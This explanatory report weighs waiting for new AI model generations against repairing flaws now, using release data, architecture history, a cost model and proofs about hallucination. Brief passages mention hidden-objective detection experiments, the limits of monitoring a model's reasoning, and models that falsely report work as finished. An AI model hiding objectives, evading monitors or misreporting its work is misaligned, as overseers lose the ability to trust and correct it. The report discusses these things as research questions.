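# Will new architectures and training data make today's AI flaws obsolete before they can be fixed?

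## What changes between model generations, and what counts as a flaw

A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions, write code or operate software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek release these models in series, and each new model replaces an older one. All of them have flaws, which in this report means repeatable ways in which a model gives wrong, unreliable or unwanted output, such as inventing references or agreeing with a user who is mistaken. Developers and their customers spend time and money removing these flaws from models that will soon have successors.

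Whether that is worth doing depends on how soon the next model arrives. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, according to the model table kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A company that built a product on Opus 4.7 might have noticed a repeatable error on the first day. To repair it, someone would have to reproduce the error, look for its cause, collect corrective examples or write a filter, and check that the fix had broken nothing else. If that took more than six weeks, Opus 4.8 would arrive before the repair was finished. But if Opus 4.8 made the same error, a company that had waited for it would have lost six weeks and would have to decide again whether to repair the error or wait.

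A generation here means a newly trained or substantially retrained model that replaces an earlier one from the same developer, and turnover means the replacement of one generation by the next, whatever changed between them. One view, which can be called the turnover view, is that turnover will remove most present flaws sooner than deliberate repair could. The opposing persistence view is that important classes of flaw survive turnover unless someone removes their cause.

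The turnover view combines three claims, that models change fast, that the changes remove flaws, and that they do so before repair would. Any of these can be false while the others are true. A developer could release a model every month but build each one on the same network and data, leaving the causes of the flaws in place. Or the changes might reliably remove a flaw but take four generations to do it, when a filter would have taken two weeks. Someone who thinks flaws persist can therefore accept that models change fast and still dispute whether the changes remove flaws, or do so sooner than repair would.

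### How fast the models change

The best public figures on how quickly the leading model is replaced come from Epoch AI, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one Capabilities Index and tracks which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader up to June 2026. Over that period, the median lead lasted about seven weeks and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

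The seven-week figure somewhat overstates the pace. Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even a rise within the margin of error, and notes that several leads would last longer under a stricter rule. The lead also passes between rivals, and a company that uses Claude does not get a new model when OpenAI moves ahead. Release dates within one series are a better guide to turnover. By Epoch AI's table, Anthropic released five successors to Claude Opus 4 between May 2025 and May 2026, or one every ten or eleven weeks. OpenAI followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 in under nine months. So the claim about speed holds for releases, but whether the causes of flaws change as quickly depends on what is different in each release.

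### The parts that can change

A developer can alter the architecture, the tokenizer, the pretraining data, the post-training, and the reasoning that the model carries out at run time.

Architecture is the structure of the network. Almost all large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which the computation for one token draws on other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes every token separately. Because attention compares tokens in pairs, the amount of computation it requires grows with the square of the length of the text.

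Most of the alternatives modify one of those two steps. A mixture of experts changes the feed-forward step by giving the layer many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an example from Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them at a time. State-space models replace attention with a running summary of fixed size. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2026) review these models in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* and find that the computation they need grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Attention still does better on tasks that require exact retrieval of something earlier in the text, which is roughly what one would expect given the summary's fixed size. Hybrids mix the two kinds of layer; one called Jamba has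 seven state-space layers for every attention layer. Diffusion language models depart further from the usual design by refining a whole passage over several passes instead of writing from left to right. This difference is relevant to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to answer questions about B.

It is fairly clear that the basic architecture of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, has changed little. Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, compared GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 and remarked on how similar they still were in structure. Developers had changed how the network encodes word order, let groups of attention heads share stored data, and replaced the activation function. His *Beyond Standard LLMs*, from November 2025, still described the largest and most capable open-weight models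 as transformers that generate text one token after another.

The attention step has changed more since then. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports keeping the transformer and, with minor adjustments, the mixture of experts, but replacing the attention mechanism with two compressed forms of it and rebuilding the connections that carry signals between layers. Raschka's *Blog and Notes* lists further hybrids from 2026, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Nemotron 3 Super. It also lists MiniMax M2, which uses full attention throughout. Mistral's earlier models limited attention to a sliding window of nearby tokens, but Mistral Small 3.1 appears to have gone back to ordinary attention.

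The motive behind most of these changes matters for the turnover view. DeepSeek's engineers introduced the new attention to reduce the computation and memory that long inputs need. At a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for stored context. A redesign made for this purpose would remove a flaw only by chance, and may equally add one.

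The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has hardly changed in this series. DeepSeek-V4 uses the V3 tokenizer plus a few special tokens, and the vocabulary still has 128,000 entries. There is therefore no reason to expect flaws caused by how words are split to have disappeared.

Pretraining data, the text from which a model learns to predict, grows and changes between generations, but developers seldom start from scratch. DeepSeek built V4's corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens on V3's, adding long documents and more languages and filtering out templated and machine-generated pages. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a corpus for V4.1-Flash that reached 45 trillion tokens and included images from the start. The engineers also removed text written by weaker models, reasoning that it mostly repeats existing information and may do harm over a long training run.

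Post-training shapes how the model answers and acts. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on good examples and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful attempts. The 2017 transformer had no post-training. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other domains, then trained a single model to match them. This replaced an earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek kept the same procedure but changed the tasks and practice environments, and it credits those changes with "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training. That is the developer's own attribution, and the network and training corpus had also changed, so a user who compares the two releases sees the combined effect of all the changes.

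Reasoning at run time is the newest of these parts. Current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the user or developer can set how many. DeepSeek-V4 has three modes, ranging from an immediate answer to a maximum-effort mode with an added instruction. A flaw may appear in one mode and not another, so users may mistake a change in the default mode for a better model.

All of this detail comes from developers who publish it, and even they withhold much. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, an open-weight release makes the trained model public but usually not the process that produced it. Outsiders lack even basic information about the commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's table gives no training-compute figure for any Claude Opus release from 4.5 to 4.8, and it marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative. When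 a flaw disappears between two of these releases, outsiders usually cannot tell which part of the model changed.

### Why a new release may contain an old model

Pretraining is expensive, so developers build several releases on one pretraining run. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, on V3, which it had introduced a month earlier. Z.ai released GLM-4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 between August and December 2025, and Epoch AI lists the same estimate of training compute for all three, 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is consistent with the three sharing one pretrained base, though matching rounded estimates are weak evidence. Smaller developers also start from other companies' models. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes one such release, BTL-3, which is a small set of parameters added to Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. A flaw that comes from a base model's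 pretraining data can therefore persist through a year of releases, while a flaw from post-training could be gone in the next one.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much changes between models. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash from scratch on the enlarged corpus, gave it nearly twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, and split the network into two halves, with the lower half preparing the stored context for the upper. Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, keeps 69 of K3's attention layers unchanged and replaces the attention mechanism in the remaining 24.

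Customers who switch to another company's model may not get a new design. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, Moonshot AI based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's architecture, and Zhipu AI used DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5. If a flaw comes from a component that these companies' models share, switching between them won't remove it.

### Instances and classes

Much of the disagreement about whether flaws disappear arises because some people count instances, which are single failing prompts, while others count classes, which are the general kinds of failure those prompts illustrate. For example, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench in July, a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, so that researchers can see whether they improve with practice. Epoch AI found little evidence that they do. A session in which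 a model repeats an error from its previous session is an instance of a broader class, failure to learn from experience.

Suppose a developer trained its next model on the rulebook and a few hundred well-played games. The model would play better and the instance would disappear, but the class could remain unchanged and show up in another game or in an accounting task. A class can also become rare while models still fail on one notorious prompt. To find out whether a class has gone, a tester needs fresh instances, preferably ones written after the model's training ended. Otherwise a good score may reflect contamination, which means that the test questions or close copies of them were in the training data.

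How broadly to define a class of flaws is also a matter of choice. No replacement will ever remove a class as broad as "makes mistakes in long tasks", but a narrow enough class covers only a handful of prompts that the next model gets right. Either side can win the argument by choosing the definition after seeing the results, so a fair test requires setting the class, and the failure rate at which it will count as removed, beforehand.

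### Four things that can happen to a flaw

In a new model generation, an earlier flaw may disappear because of general changes not aimed at it (by-product removal), disappear because someone set out to remove it (targeted repair), remain (persistence), or be replaced by a different flaw. DeepSeek's tests of its own base models, before post-training, probably include examples of several of these outcomes. The scores below come from *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, and higher is better.

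| Test | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| School mathematics in English (GSM8K) | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| School mathematics in several languages (MGSM) | 81.3 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 80.2 |

The factual questions are the closest example of a flaw being removed as a by-product. V4-Pro answers nearly twice as many correctly as V3.2 did. DeepSeek attributes V4-Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller size, so much of V4-Pro's gain probably came from increased size. But V4-Pro still misses almost half the questions, and a customer who moved from it to the newer but smaller V4.1-Flash would have lost some of the gain.

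Scores on the hard reasoning tasks stayed about the same through two changes of architecture and a great deal of new data. This suggests that the same flaws persisted, but similar totals could also result from different errors in each model, or from faulty questions that no model can answer "correctly". Telling these explanations apart would require checking the individual answers.

The two mathematics tests show that a new model can improve in one area and get worse in another. Between V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash, the English score rose by about two points, while the multilingual score fell by more than five, to just below V3.2's. These are base-model scores, so they don't show whether post-training closed that gap before release. A change of architecture can also involve a trade-off. Replacing attention with state-space layers reduces the computation needed for long inputs but, on the evidence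 that Somvanshi and colleagues collected, makes exact retrieval worse.

Targeted repair doesn't show up in a table like this one, because from outside it looks the same as by-product removal. DeepSeek asks employees to use its latest model in their daily work, collects the failures they submit, and uses them to build training tasks for the next model. A user who finds an old error gone from V4.1-Flash may credit the new generation, when an employee had reported that error months earlier. Such cases count against the turnover view even though the flaw disappeared with the new model, because the repair would not have happened if everyone at DeepSeek had decided to wait.

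## The arguments for waiting and for repairing now

People have long asked whether to start a job now or wait for better tools, and the most precise analysis of this question comes from writing about interstellar travel. Those who advise companies to plan for the next AI model have borrowed that analysis, but its author drew nearly the opposite lesson.

### The wait calculation

A spacecraft moving at 150 kilometres a second would take 12,000 years to reach Barnard's Star, six light years away. A faster ship launched centuries later would overtake it, and a still faster one might overtake that, so there never seems to be a good time to leave. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap and showed that there is a best date to depart if speeds grow steadily.

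Suppose the speed of spacecraft doubles every century. A crew that leaves after 300 years travels for 1,500 years and arrives in year 1,800, while one that leaves after 690 years travels for only 100 and arrives in year 790. Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, quotes this example from Kennedy's paper. Leaving after 900 years cuts the journey to 23 years, but the crew arrives in year 923. The crew arrives earliest if it leaves after about 640 years and travels for 144. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's own optimum for growth of 1.4% a year, which is almost the same, at 635 years of waiting and 145 of travel.

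In this example, each extra year of waiting shortens the journey by about 0.7%. Waiting leads to an earlier arrival only while the journey takes more than 144 years, because only then is 0.7% of it more than a year. This is why long jobs can be worth postponing when short ones are not. By the same rule, waiting for better tools would finish a five-month repair sooner only if each month of waiting cut the work by more than a month, or over 20%.

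Kennedy used the calculation to argue against waiting indefinitely. He called it irrational to stay at home for fear that later technology would make the journey redundant, because growth might change and make an earlier departure better. He also thought a breakthrough big enough to justify waiting was unlikely. A reader of Centauri Dreams raised a different objection, using an example from computing. A calculation that took him a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982 would later have taken under two hours on a cheap home computer. But if everyone had waited for the cheap computer, nobody would have bought the machines whose sales paid for its development. DeepSeek's reliance on reported failures is similar.

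### Building for the next model

Ethan Mollick, who develops teaching games at the Wharton business school, applied the calculation to AI in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, published on his site One Useful Thing when GPT-4 was still the strongest model. He and the designer Justin Gary had built a game that led teams through the steps of coming up with new ideas, and they were discussing an improved version when GPT-4 appeared. Mollick then wrote instructions that took the AI through similar steps, and it produced a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. Prompts also replaced much of the custom software that he and his colleagues had spent years developing for business simulations. Mollick concluded of both projects that "we could have waited."

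Mollick suggests that anyone planning a project ask how long it will take, how far AI will advance in that time, and how much work the better AI would save. Waiting may be right if it saves more time than it uses up. He also warns of a learning trap, in which people who wait never learn enough to use the better tool. He says he could not have had an AI help him build a game if he hadn't spent years building games, so his examples support waiting less than they first appear to.

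OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given bolder advice. According to Mollick, he apparently told a group of entrepreneurs that building around GPT-4's limitations would be a mistake because GPT-5 would fix most of them. Altman has also said that 95% of startups should bet on rapid improvement, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup*. He expected GPT-5 to overtake products built solely on GPT-4 if it was as big an advance as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, so a founder who took the advice literally would have waited well over a year from the date of Mollick's essay.

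Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, gives similar advice. "We build for the model six months from now," he said in a podcast interview excerpted in Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*. According to *All insights*, a set of notes on the same interview, his team keeps having to choose between doing work now that extends what the tool can do by perhaps 10 to 20% and waiting for the next model. The advice has spread to customers, and Anthropic's *Q&A* with engineers at the company Ramp presents them as refusing to build for today's model.

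Altman and Cherny both work for companies that sell models, and they benefit if customers expect the next one to be much better. They could still be right, and they know more than outsiders about what is coming. But their advice mostly concerns missing abilities, which lose a company some customers until the next model arrives. If a product gives people false medical information, waiting for the next model lets it keep doing harm. Cherny's team also does a great deal of work while it waits. He says the engineers constantly rewrite Claude Code and remove tools that a newer model no longer needs, so no part of it is more than six months old.

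The comparison with starships fails in one important way. Kennedy (2013) notes that the voyagers' technology stays the same once they leave. One of Mollick's readers pointed out that a software team can change models halfway through a project and keep its understanding of the problem, its data and its tests. On this view, teams should prepare for the next model, which they can do while working on the present one.

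### If the whole approach changes

In a 2018 post on his site foldl.me, the language researcher Jon Gauthier gave a more radical reason to doubt early repairs. He had just attended a workshop on AI safety, where many people assumed that solving the safety problems of present systems would help with far more powerful ones. Gauthier argued that this depends on whether the later systems belong to the same technological paradigm, meaning the tools and procedures engineers use to build them.

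His example is New York in the 1890s, which had more than 100,000 horses, whose manure threatened public health. The city could not grow without transport, so it seemed sensible to get better at removing the waste. Contractors carted the manure to designated blocks, and factories turned the carcasses into glue and fertiliser. Then cars replaced horses, and the manure problem gave way to exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which no planner in the 1890s could have prepared for.

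Gauthier distinguished two ways in which early work can lose its value. The problem may vanish, as the manure did, or it may remain while the old solution becomes useless. People still needed protection from collisions after cars replaced horses, but nothing that stopped a runaway horse resembles an airbag or a stop light. Waiting to repair an AI flaw helps only if the flaw disappears, because a flaw that persists still needs a repair even when the earlier one doesn't carry over.

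Gauthier listed features of machine learning that might not last, including the separation of training from use, learning by small adjustments guided by a gradient, reinforcement learning, and the idea that a system optimises a distinct objective. He expected most of the list to be obsolete within decades, though he called this only an intuition. Eight years later, most of the list still describes how developers build language models. They still use reinforcement learning, so they still face the problem of specifying rewards, which Gauthier gave as an example of a problem that might disappear. But eight years is a short test of a claim about decades, and researchers' expectations changed a great deal in that time. Daniel Filan, one of 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo,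 the program that mastered the board game Go. He wondered whether expecting it to resemble a language model was the same mistake.

Seven of the people interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model with some changes, and four expected something quite different. The sample was small and not representative. More recently, *Foom & Doom 2* renewed Gauthier's doubt, arguing that future AIs will be unlike current language models and harder to make safe, partly because reinforcement learning is more dangerous than pretraining on text. If that is right, a new paradigm would bring worse flaws.

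### What can outlive a model

Even if Gauthier is right and the most important systems in ten years are not language models, much of today's repair work would probably still be useful, because it does not depend on the network inside the system.

Behavioural tests are the clearest case of work that carries over to new architectures, since they need only inputs and outputs. Someone who has written a thousand conversations in which a user is confidently mistaken can run them on any system that converses and count how often it agrees with the user. The software that runs the tests and sorts the results can also be reused. A team that has done this work on one model will know on the first day whether the next one has the same flaw, sooner than a team that waited and still has to build the tests.

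Experimental designs can also transfer, even when the results do not. Researchers sometimes deliberately train a flaw into a model to study it. For instance, one group gives a model a hidden objective, and a second group tries to discover it without being told what it is. Anyone who can train the new kind of system could repeat the experiment and see whether the same detection methods work. Much of the original study's value is in its question and the way it tries to answer it.

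The future of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, is less clear. Researchers commonly divide a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at any moment, and work out what each one responds to. This may also work on other architectures, because any system with broad knowledge needs only a little of it for a given task. Systems trained on data about the same world may also form similar internal representations, though this is still a hypothesis. If they do, researchers might be able to translate an unfamiliar system's components into ones they already understand.

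Repairing today's language models could also help indirectly, because they will probably be used to build, test and monitor their successors. A model that reports work as finished when it isn't would be unreliable for checking its successor, so repairing that flaw now could matter even if the successor has an entirely different design.

Some methods clearly would not transfer. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) points out that monitoring a model's written reasoning is useless for a system that doesn't reason in natural language. A questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in language models may still run on a different system but no longer predict how that system behaves. That failure would be easy to miss, so someone would have to validate the questionnaire again. The argument for transfer is strongest when the new system is about as capable as current ones and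 people can train it to do specific things. It gives much less assurance about a system far beyond human ability.

Repairs can also fail to spread simply because nobody has to adopt them. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* notes that most current techniques for making models behave as intended take extra effort, and that a developer can skip them or undo another developer's work. So even a repair that would work in the next model a customer uses may be missing from it.

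Two of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* offered a different argument for working on current models, which is that researchers can only study systems that exist. This holds even if later models turn out to be unlike current ones. The experts compared it to watching for a truck coming towards you even though heart disease is statistically more likely to kill you. The argument seems right as a reason to do some work now, though it doesn't settle how much.

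Researchers still disagree about how much more alignment research is needed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative research on keeping AI under human control. But he thinks current strategies will be enough, so he credits deliberate repair rather than the replacement of today's systems. By contrast, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reports that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the startup Timaeus have founded a new organisation, Sequent, because they think "alignment is not on track".

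### How little anyone can predict

Both views depend on some estimate of what future models will be able to do. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, argues that nobody should be confident about this. He would not have been surprised if models outperformed human experts at most intellectual work within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways.

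Carlini argues that no known law sets a hard limit on language models. People who expect such a limit often compare the models to a tower built to reach the moon, which gets closer with every floor but can never arrive. Carlini replies that physics explains why the tower fails, and language models have no comparable known law. Critics have instead named things that models supposedly could not do, and models have since done several of them, at least in part. One was learning from a few examples, but OpenAI's o3 solved visual puzzles from fewer than four, at great expense. Another was surpassing their training data, but models trained on the games of weak chess players played better than any of those games. Around 2021, Carlini himself was sure that predicting the next word could never yield more than a few coherent paragraphs.

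This record partly supports the turnover view. Most of Carlini's examples concern abilities, and a model that can do something once, at high cost, may still fail at it regularly in ordinary use. He also expects a fundamental obstacle to appear eventually, though he admits he has no idea what it will be. His example of a plateau is the American space programme. Its share of the federal budget rose about forty-fold in seven years, then halved within five more, and half a century after the last Moon landing nobody had returned. Language models have also advanced through rapidly rising spending, but there has been no such halt so far, and according to Epoch AI's record the leading score has kept rising since he wrote.

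Carlini advises sceptics to commit in advance to a set of tasks that people find trivial but that the sceptics believe no model will soon manage. He put the chance that models would succeed within a year or two at about 70%. The same advice applies to people who expect flaws to disappear, and it would have helped in the dispute between the blogger Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus over what later models' success on old failing prompts proves. Carlini's 70% estimate for a whole set of tasks also doesn't guarantee that new models will fix the one flaw a particular company has to deal with.

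### A worked comparison

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose each generation lasts G months and each replacement removes the flaw with probability p. A repair takes R months, starts on the first day of a generation, and carries over to every later model. Assume that the replacements are independent and that the flaw never returns once removed.

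If a new model arrives every G months and each one has probability p of removing the flaw, someone who waits has the flaw for the first G months, for the next G months with probability 1 − p, for the G months after that with probability (1 − p)², and so on. This adds up to an average of G/p months. If G is 2 months, which is slightly less time than Anthropic has been taking to replace Claude Opus, the flaw lasts 4 months on average when p is 0.5 and 20 months when p is 0.1.

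If R is 5 months, the repair arrives halfway through the third generation and the sum ends there, at 2 + 2(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which is 3.25 months when p is 0.5 and 4.61 months when p is 0.1. The chance that the flaw is still present when the repair arrives is (1 − p)², or 25% and 81% respectively.

These results show how sensible people can reach opposite conclusions. If the team stops as soon as a new model removes the flaw, then at p = 0.5 it works 3.25 months on average to spare users three weeks of the flaw. That is worthwhile only if preventing a month of the flaw is worth more than four months of the team's work. At p = 0.1, the team works 4.61 months on average and spares users more than 15 months of the flaw, so the repair is worthwhile even if preventing a month of the flaw is worth only a third of a month's work.

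G matters as much as p. For a flaw that comes from pretraining, G may be closer to a year than to two months. If G is 12 months, waiting takes 24 months on average even when p is 0.5, and the five-month repair is always finished before the first replacement arrives.

Suppose a repair works only on the model that is current when the team finishes it. If the team finishes in month 5 and a new model replaces the repaired one in month 6, the repair helps for at most one month, and waiting looks nearly as good as repairing. But a quick patch can be worth making again for every model, and even a slow repair may produce tests and a diagnosis that make the next one quick. The table compares these cases by the average number of months that users have the flaw.

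| What the team does | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 4 | 20 |
| Makes a five-month repair that carries over | 3.25 | 4.61 |
| Makes a five-month repair that lasts for one model | 3.75 | 19.19 |
| Makes a five-month repair, then needs half a month to redo it on each new model | 3.38 | 8.26 |
| Makes a half-month patch again for every model | 1 | 5 |

In the fourth row, the knowledge behind the repair carries over to the next model, but the repair itself never does. At p = 0.1, that knowledge removes more than half of the time users would otherwise spend with the flaw. This is the strongest reason to take the arguments about transfer seriously. It also answers part of Gauthier's objection, because the work of finding a solution can still be useful when the solution fails on the next model. The last row suggests that teams should look for a crude filter before they attempt a full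 repair.

*If the harm is severe or irreversible*, averages are the wrong measure, because one bad outcome may be too many. Suppose each month with the flaw carries a 2% chance of a disaster. At p = 0.1, the chance of at least one disaster is about 29% for a team that waits and 9% for a team that makes the lasting repair. At p = 0.5, the figures are 7.6% and 6.3%. If the disaster is bad enough, none of these risks is acceptable, and the team should restrict or withdraw the feature until the flaw is gone. Carlini raises a related worry, that models will make things up rarely enough for companies to trust them with important decisions. A new generation could then make a flaw less frequent but more dangerous, because people would have stopped checking.

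If half of a product's flaws have a p of 0.5 and the other half have a p of 0.1, the average p of 0.3 would suggest a wait of under seven months. The average wait is actually 12 months, because the flaws with the lower p last so much longer. The same arithmetic applies to a single flaw whose p is equally likely to be either figure. Uncertainty of the kind Carlini describes therefore tends to favour repair, because repair limits how long the flaw can last.

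A team can also learn from which flaws survive. Stubborn flaws make up 64% of those remaining after one replacement and 85% after three. A team could reasonably wait for one replacement and then repair whatever is left. Compared with repairing everything immediately, this saves about a month of work per flaw but leaves users with each flaw for about a month longer. That is probably worthwhile for a minor annoyance, but the team needs to write tests before the new model arrives so that it can check which flaws are left.

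## Mathematical results on which flaws a new architecture could remove

The worked comparison depends on p, the chance that a replacement removes a flaw, and for most flaws nobody knows p. For a few, researchers have proved that every model of a certain kind must fail in a certain way. If a proof assumes a particular architecture, it no longer applies when developers change the architecture, and the flaw may disappear. A proof that assumes only a training objective or a property of the data still applies after the change.

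*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a flaw that depends on architecture. Trigram models, which dominated the field in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction when the sentence begins with "He". Suppose it continues with "her mind" with probability q and "his mind" otherwise. It is then wrong with probability 1 − q in the "She" sentence and q in the "He" sentence. The average is one half whatever q is, so more training text cannot help. A transformer can use the first word of the sentence, so the proof does not apply to it. The new architecture made it possible to remove a flaw that no repair to the trigram model could have removed.

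### Why pretraining produces false statements

The paper's main result needs no assumption about architecture. It concerns hallucinations, which the authors define as plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They prove that pretraining would lead to errors like this even if the training text contained no errors. A revised version of the argument later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

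The proof compares writing text with the easier task of judging whether a text is valid. It divides the plausible texts a model might produce into valid ones, V, and errors, E. A base model gives every text a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to E. The judging task is a quiz in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to answer the quiz by accepting a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejecting it otherwise.

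Mistakes in the quiz imply mistakes in writing. If the model accepts an error, that error has a probability above 1/|E| but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the quiz mistakes. The model may also reject valid texts, which means that it gives them low probabilities. Suppose such texts make up 30% of the training distribution. A model whose probabilities match that distribution overall must also give about 30% of its own probability to texts below the threshold. The valid ones can absorb at most |V|/|E| of this, so the rest falls on errors. Together these steps give:

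error rate ≥ 2 × quiz mistake rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their actual share of the training distribution. It is small when the model is calibrated, as a weather forecaster is if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. This is where the proof uses the training objective. If the model gave those texts too much or too little probability in total, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its training score, so pretraining tends to bring δ close to zero.

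For a person whose birthday never appeared in the training data, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". No judge can do better than chance on the dates, so the quiz mistake rate is 50% if the answers to such questions in the training text are always dates. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, before subtracting δ. A model that picked dates at random would be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is nearly exact in this case.

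### Facts that appear only once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often facts missing from a corpus will come up. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. A model could memorise the facts that appear once, but their share indicates what proportion of questions will concern facts it has never seen.

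The exact bound subtracts some corrections from that share, which can be written s:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any one question. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. If s is 20%, |E| is 364 wrong dates and δ is zero, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for a million. For 10,000 examples, it guarantees no minimum error rate.

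The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* covers any learning algorithm. A model's output cannot depend on answers missing from its training data, so those answers can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training, and no architecture can anticipate a random draw. The supplement also describes a simple calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen and otherwise guesses as often as the training text gives answers. Its error rate is close to s, so nobody could prove a much higher bound under the same assumptions.

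A new generation of models can therefore lower this floor only by changing its training data, not its architecture. Adding a second source for each obscure fact would reduce s, whereas adding a large collection of local obituaries might increase it. The growth of DeepSeek's training data from 32 to 45 trillion tokens could therefore have raised or lowered s.

The bound also leaves many errors unexplained. Country capitals appear so often that s is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Spelling follows patterns, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes spelling errors as disappearing with scale. Most publications appear in several places, so the bound predicts few invented references, yet models have often produced them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. If so, a better architecture or an attached database could remove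 much of that flaw.

Some of the assumptions make the bound conservative, because errors in the training text, or several ways of writing one fact, would probably raise the true error rate. Other assumptions limit where the bound applies. *Innovation* (2026) finds that one version of an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala gives no useful bound once the corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. A further assumption about how probability is distributed removes this dependence on corpus size.

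### Abstaining and looking facts up

These results concern base models, but most people use models that have also been post-trained. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it uses a database of questions and a calculator to answer what it can, and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system abstains far more often than ordinary text does, so δ is large and the bound no longer implies a minimum error rate. Post-training can also make a language model abstain more often, so a released model can have a lower error rate than its base model even if the pretraining objective never changes.

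Letting a model look facts up also helps, because a fact missing from its training data may be on a web page. But some people's birthdays aren't listed anywhere, so a model asked for one must still guess or abstain. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) adds that a model can misread what it retrieves or fail to resolve a conflict between two sources.

### Why the usual tests reward guessing

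A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but post-training has not taught models to do so reliably. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

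Their alternative is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model has a chance c of being right, answering earns it c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then averages 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and one with a 70% chance averages 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

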